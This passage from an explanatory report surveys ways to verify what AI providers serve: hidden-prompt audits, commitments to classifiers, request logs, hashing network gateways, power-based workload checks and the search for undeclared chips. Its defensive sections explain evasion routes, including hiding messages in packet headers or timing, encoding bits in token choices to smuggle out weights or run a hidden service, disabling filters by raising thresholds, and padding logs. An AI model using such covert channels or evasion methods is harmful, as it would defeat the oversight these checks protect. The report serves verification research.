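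Another approach is to look for a hidden instruction to write at length. Customers usually pay by the token, so a provider can earn more by secretly giving the model this instruction. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that such an instruction has a large effect the first time and a much smaller one when repeated, because the model is already less likely to end its answer.

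The audit sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. Suppose an honest service's answers grow from 200 tokens to 1,500, while another service's grow from 2,000 to 2,300. The second service's small increase suggests that something was already lengthening its answers. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights or any earlier answers for comparison.

On four open-weight models, the audit scored 85.1% on average across different shares of manipulated requests, with fewer than 2% false positives. The false positive rate stayed below 2% when ordinary system prompts asked the model to be helpful or safe. The audit flagged seven of 15 real services. A flag doesn't prove there is a hidden instruction, because further training or text added to the customer's question can have the same effect.

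The same idea might work for safety instructions. If a service already tells its model to be careful with medical questions, adding a similar instruction should change the answers less than if it did not. But the answers of a model trained to be careful would also change less, even without an existing instruction, so a small change would be hard to interpret.

### Committing to the hidden instructions

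In Song's design for partial proofs, the provider commits to the hidden prompts as well as the weights, but keeps the prompts in a separate part of the commitment, with the secret sampling key. Each proof shows that the model received the committed prompt along with the customer's text. The provider pads the prompt to a fixed length to hide its actual length.

If the provider changes the prompt, the public identifier changes too, but the commitment to the weights stays the same. Customers can then tell that something other than the weights has changed, though it could be the sampling key rather than the prompt. If xAI had used a system like this when Grok's prompt was edited, it would have had to announce a new identifier or its proofs would have failed.

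After every change, Song's current version has to repeat the proof that the published commitment is well formed. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, the full set-up proof took about an hour on one GPU. This would be inconvenient for a provider that edits its prompt several times a day.

A customer who checks such a proof learns that the provider used the committed prompt, but not what the prompt contains. An auditor could read the prompt, confirm that it matches the commitment and publish an assessment. If the provider is willing to publish the prompt, it could commit to the prompt separately from the sampling key and reveal the random string, so that anyone could confirm the match. In either case, the proof does not show that the model obeys the prompt's instructions.

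### Secret classifiers

Developers have good reasons to keep their classifiers for the most dangerous subjects secret. Anyone with a copy could privately test thousands of disguised requests, without the developer noticing or closing their account, and then use only the ones that worked. Jin and colleagues describe this attack on public guardrails, but an attacker targeting these classifiers might be trying to build a weapon.

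Song's system doesn't cover outside classifiers, but a provider could commit to a classifier separately from the main model and give it its own identifier and proofs. The current rules accept an empty response if a public code indicates that a classifier blocked the request, so the customer has to take the provider's word that it did.

A useful commitment has to cover the classifier's weights, the cut-off for blocking text, and the code that acts on the result. Many classifiers return a score, and the service blocks anything above the cut-off, so a provider could turn the filter off by raising the cut-off far enough, without changing the weights. The proof or signed statement must also show that the classifier was run on the text the customer sent or received. The provider could then prove that a particular secret filter ran on an answer, but the customer still couldn't tell a good filter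 from one that approves everything.

Someone has to inspect the system to find out whether its safety measures are running. An auditor inside the company can test the classifier on dangerous requests and list the accounts that are exempt. Comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of classifier results might have exposed Anthropic's gap early, since the flag had also turned off the logging. Outside reviewers sometimes disagree in public with a company that has shown them confidential material. METR, for example, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But an inspection only covers the system as it was on the day of the visit.

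Anyone can send test queries to the live service, but the results are easy to misread. If the service refuses a dangerous question, the classifier may still be off, because the model can refuse on its own. A better test question is harmless enough for the model to answer but close enough to a forbidden subject to trigger the classifier. Such questions can stop working when the provider retrains the classifier. For example, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests, so a tester who reused the old questions could have wrongly concluded that the classifier was off.

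The provider and an auditor could instead agree on a harmless phrase that always triggers the filter, much as antivirus programs all recognise a standard test file. This would show that the filter was connected, but a provider could write a rule that caught only that phrase. Test queries also can't check the Anthropic classifiers that search for attacks after the conversation, because these don't change the answer. Each query tests only the service it is sent through, so the public could not have discovered the gap on the contractors' platforms by sending queries to Claude's ordinary service.

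| Evidence | Does the filter exist? | Did it run? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | Some file does | Unknown | Unknown |
| Commitment with a proof or signed statement for each answer | Yes | Yes, on that answer | Unknown |
| Auditor's inspection | Yes | On the traffic the auditor examines | On the auditor's tests |
| Test queries | Probably | Probably, on those queries | On similar queries |

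The methods work best together. A classifier could go through the same two stages as an audited model. Its commitment would appear first in the auditor's report and then in the signed statement for each answer.

Who should check the statements depends on whom the filter protects. The clinic has good reason to check that a filter for bad medical advice is running, because it would suffer if the filter were off. Somebody who wants help with a weapon would not report that a misuse filter was off. For misuse filters, the provider would therefore have to keep the statements for all its traffic, including traffic from contractors and exempt accounts, and let an auditor or regulator choose which ones to examine.

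## Can a provider show that it serves nothing else?

A provider can come close to showing this for the answers its customers receive, if it publishes a list of those answers and enough customers check the list. Nobody can yet show this for a whole data centre. The most detailed design for doing so exists only on paper and in a small simulation, and it covers only machines that the provider has declared.

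Every method so far gives the verifier evidence only about particular answers. The clinic's host could prove every answer the clinic asks about and still run a different model for other customers, for its own staff or on other machines. If the host answers a million requests a day and 500 come from the clinic, perfect proofs for all 500 would cover only 0.05% of the host's answers.

### Traffic that customers can count

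The host could give the clinic a commitment to Llama 3.3 70B and a pharmacy chain a commitment to a cheaper model under the same name. Both customers' proofs would pass. To rule this out, the host has to publish one commitment for each model name, and customers have to check that they all hold the same one. Two customers could do this easily by hashing their copies and comparing the results. A public log like the ones Apple and Google keep for their server software would let everyone compare at once.

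The host might also notice that only the clinic asks for proofs, and use the cheaper model for everyone else. Asking for a proof only after the answer arrives doesn't help for long, because a customer who has asked before will probably ask again. An auditor therefore has to pick at random from all customers' requests, after the host has answered them, and check those.

To check that the host serves nothing else, the auditor needs a complete list of requests, and the host could leave out the ones the cheaper model answered. A hash tree makes such omissions risky. At the end of each day, the host hashes every request together with its answer, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one value is left. It publishes that value and the number of requests. Any customer can then ask the host to show that a particular request is on the list. For a million requests, this takes about 20 hashes,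 since 2²⁰ is about a million. If the host leaves out 1,000 requests and customers check a random 1% of their requests, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

The clinic also has to be able to prove that it sent a missing request, or the host could accuse it of making the request up. A signed receipt with each answer, in a format like the one *AEX* describes, would provide that proof. The auditor and the customers also have to compare the published values they see, so that the host can't show the auditor a different list from the one it shows customers.

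The host could still pad the list. Suppose it substitutes 1,000 of its 10,000 answers, then adds 90,000 fake requests and answers them with the genuine model. The share of substituted answers falls from 10% to 1%, so the auditor needs 299 checks instead of 29. But the host would have to run the genuine model 90,000 extra times to avoid running it 1,000 times, which only makes sense if the fake requests are very short.

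All of this relies on customers who would object to a substitution. Nobody outside the company would notice if a request from the host's own staff were missing, and a customer who wants a banned version of a model has no reason to report receiving it.

### Accounting for the machines

To cover staff and secret customers, a verifier has to account for what the provider's chips are doing. Much of the research on this concerns agreements between rival states, which can't rely on each other's auditors or courts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that states may widely deploy powerful models only after evaluating their risks to international security. A state that wanted to check another's compliance would have to establish that:

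- the declared models produced the outputs claimed for them;
- those models have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test;
- the other state has accounted for all the work in its known data centres;
- it has no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

Replay and cryptographic proofs can link an output to a declared model, but they don't reveal undeclared work or hidden chips. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that together cover the whole list:

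| Layer | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and states may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate the total work done, and a trusted cluster re-runs part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and someone has to build the trusted clusters |
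| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report undeclared work | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather their own evidence | Hard for third parties to check |

In principle, any one of these layers could verify compliance if a state implemented it fully, and several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people need less preparation. They may suit this problem quite well, because a large secret AI service would need engineers and users, any of whom could reveal it.

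### A gateway that hashes everything

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes one kind of network tap in detail. The tap, called a Secure Gateway Device, sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and hashes the contents of all traffic in both directions. This includes traffic to the company's other sites, so the device would cover answers to staff who work elsewhere as well as to customers.

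If the clinic's host ran such a device, an answer would leave the building like this:

1. The server sends the answer towards the gateway in packets, before the host encrypts it for the internet.
2. A component called the Active Warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. A hash processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
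4. The hash, and nothing else, travels to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. Both sides record the time.
5. The host keeps the full text, and the verifier keeps the hash.

The Warden is there because the host could otherwise hide messages in details nobody examines. Every connection uses a port number, for example, and choosing 5001 instead of 5000 sends one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The host could also encode messages in the gaps between packets.

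Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters, which passively copy a light signal into a second fibre, let the host confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. They also let both sides confirm that the Warden is using the right replacement values. Those values have to be random, and a side that chose them alone could use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them together. Each commits to a string of bits, both reveal their strings, and the result has a 1 wherever the strings differ. If the host's string is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each committed before seeing the other's string.

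Weeks later, the verifier can pick any stored hash and ask the host to explain it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the host sent the clinic a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer to another customer. The hash then covers the clinic's whole answer and the first 30 tokens of the other one. The host has to produce both questions and both answers. A separate facility re-runs them on the declared model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the host had used an undeclared model for the other customer, the re-run would give different tokens. If the host supplied a false record to hide this, the hash wouldn't match.

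The hashes come from network traffic, so the host can't leave a customer off the list, as it could if it wrote the list itself. It also can't prepare for the checks, because it doesn't know which hashes the verifier will pick.

### What exists so far

The gateway is a design that Cankaya and colleagues have simulated in Python at about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times as much. They argue that hardware can close this gap, since companies already sell most of the parts. The German stock exchange, for instance, uses dozens of similar network taps to timestamp trades, and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

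Storage is affordable even on pessimistic assumptions. If each of the 100,000 GPUs generates 2,000 tokens per second and every token is sent in its own 200-byte message, the provider has to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. Sending several tokens per message and compressing the records would reduce the storage cost considerably.

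Sending one token per message also creates a privacy problem. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier could hash a message containing each one and look up what the provider sent. Time stamps and other unpredictable details in the messages may prevent this. If they don't, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

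The answers themselves can carry hidden messages, which is the harder problem. If the replay test tolerates small rounding differences, a dishonest provider can sometimes choose between two acceptable tokens, and its choices can encode about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full load, this is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

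A provider could also use this channel to run a hidden service. Identifying one token out of about 150,000 takes roughly 17 bits, so the provider could hide one token for every 170 it declares, or more with compression. The cluster could then send more than two million hidden tokens per second. This worst case assumes that the provider manipulates every answer and that its accomplices receive them all. Exact replay would nearly close the channel, which is another reason to prefer serving software that gives identical results every time.

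The design also works only if the gateway is the only way for data to leave the building. Inspectors would have to check that there are no other data cables and that nobody is sending signals by radio or through the power lines. The design does not include these checks or the search for undeclared chips.

### A facility that both sides trust

The re-runs need a place where the provider's weights and its customers' conversations can enter but only a verdict can leave. The provider worries that the verifier will steal its secrets, while the verifier worries that the provider will rig the machines to approve false records.

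*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes separating the collection of evidence from its evaluation. Network taps collect the evidence, and computers with no outside connection re-run a random sample of the records. The same equipment could check various rules, including one that allows only approved models to run. If the facility reports only "pass" or "fail" for each check, 3,200 checks can reveal at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. That is far too little to leak a model, but it could be enough to leak a sensitive fact about one customer.

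Rival states would find it hard to agree on a chip they both trust. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that they can do without one by repeating the computation, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. For example, each side could supply its own computer, and the facility could accept a result only if the two computers agreed. Both sides would then have to trust only simple analog components that either can inspect.

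Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the re-runs, and the system overview treats them as a second option if they mature. They would keep the weights out of the facility, but the auditor would still have to read the conversations being checked.

### Work that never leaves the building

A gateway makes it difficult to send out the results of secret work, but it doesn't stop the work. A company could have an undeclared model write and test code inside the data centre for months, then send out only a short summary.

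One way to detect undeclared work is to compare the declared work with the total that the chips could have done. Suppose 100,000 GPUs can write 200 million tokens per second and the power meters show full load, but the provider has declared only 150 million. A quarter of the capacity is then unaccounted for. The provider might reply that its software is inefficient. To check that, the verifier would need a good estimate of how much power each kind of work should take, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

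Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a more direct use of electrical measurements. He recorded a GPU's supply current for 23.4 hours with a sensor outside the chip, while the GPU was idle, training a model or answering requests (inference). He fitted a detection program only to recordings of the permitted activities, idling and inference. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When short periods of training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 training periods, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

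At that alarm rate, 100,000 GPUs would raise more than 11,000 alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to act on patterns across many chips rather than single alarms. A dishonest operator could also corrupt the method by secretly running training while the verifier recorded the "permitted" work. The program could then miss hidden training later without raising any alarms on the declared work. Kimpson was looking for training, and an undeclared model answering questions would probably look much more like the permitted work than training does.

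Other proposals to restrict data centres to inference have the same limitation. Cankaya and colleagues cite Scher and Thiergart (2024), who explored using network equipment to enforce bandwidth limits that separate one kind of work from another. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second and 200 bytes per token, a server with eight GPUs sends about 3.2 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending a full update to a model with 400 billion weights, which is 400 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, would take about 35 hours. Ordinary training exchanges updates far more often, so a limit near that rate would block it, though training methods that communicate less might get around the limit. The limit would not stop a provider from running an undeclared chatbot, whose traffic would easily fit within it.

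*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for checking that each output depends only on fixed weights and a short input. Inference can meet this condition, but frontier training cannot, because each step depends on everything the earlier steps changed. The protocols are meant to work without exposing the developer's secrets or interrupting its service. They could help enforce a pause on training, but a regulator would still need to identify the weights to know whether the approved version is the only one in service.

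Companies could also report how they use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for regular reports checked by outside auditors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database that would record the computing time, type of work, user and model for every job, with separate categories for customers' requests and internal ones. An auditor could use it to find out how much of a company's inference the proofs cover, which an ordinary customer can't know. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. At a company with 200,000 GPUs, an error that size could leave the equivalent of 12,000 GPUs running full time unaccounted for.

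### Chips that nobody declared

A provider can get around all of these checks by running the other model somewhere else. Lifland points out that almost any limit on AI development has this problem, because a company can always try to do the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. To find hidden sites, Baker and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and supplement these with satellite images and public information.

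Hidden inference is harder to find than hidden frontier training. The proposals from Baker and colleagues are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Serving a model takes far fewer chips. Eight H100s were enough for Llama 4 Maverick. A company could put a server like that in an ordinary office building, or rent one from a cloud provider under another name, and serve an unapproved model to a small group of customers without satellites detecting it.

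A provider can hide a small service more easily than a large one. An undeclared service with a hundred million users would need thousands of chips and many employees, and it would generate a lot of visible traffic. A verifier would have a reasonable chance of finding it, but can't rule out a service for 50 people. That limit may be acceptable if the aim is to stop a company from saving money by giving most of its customers a cheaper model. It is a much more serious problem if the undeclared model could help a few people build a weapon.

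### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is that none of this is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training, if made today, would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but Baker and colleagues also say that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. David replies that better tools would let the data centres turn back on, which would make a treaty less costly and so more likely.

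Ansari is more optimistic about readiness than about security. He rates 15 of the 20 ways he examined to monitor, verify or control models in use as already having a commercial product behind them. This rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could depend on it. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed with five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The ratings also assume that a commercial provider is running the model. These controls largely don't reach open-weight models on people's own machines, and a gateway wouldn't help with those.

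Concerns about secrecy could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Lawfare notes that states fear revealing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, while companies fear revealing the ideas that give them an advantage over competitors. Both would worry about a gateway that hashes every message a company sends and a building where outsiders re-run its models. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest limiting it to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The size limit would leave small hosts unchecked.

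There is also disagreement about whether inference is the right thing to check. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the field's effort into this research, but doesn't oppose it. A system that can only confirm inference from approved models would support a complete pause on training. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder technically, but it would let some training continue, which governments may find easier to accept.

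*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that many agreements can be verified without speculative technology. Under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it concludes that existing hardware is enough for some agreements, while others would require major investment in new infrastructure. These agreements are between states, which can send inspectors, use intelligence and impose penalties, whereas the clinic can do none of these things.

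Anthropic describes its proofs as only one possible part of a toolkit for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. Researchers are trying to extend what such proofs cover. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation went into training a model. Even with such proofs, someone would still have to count the chips.
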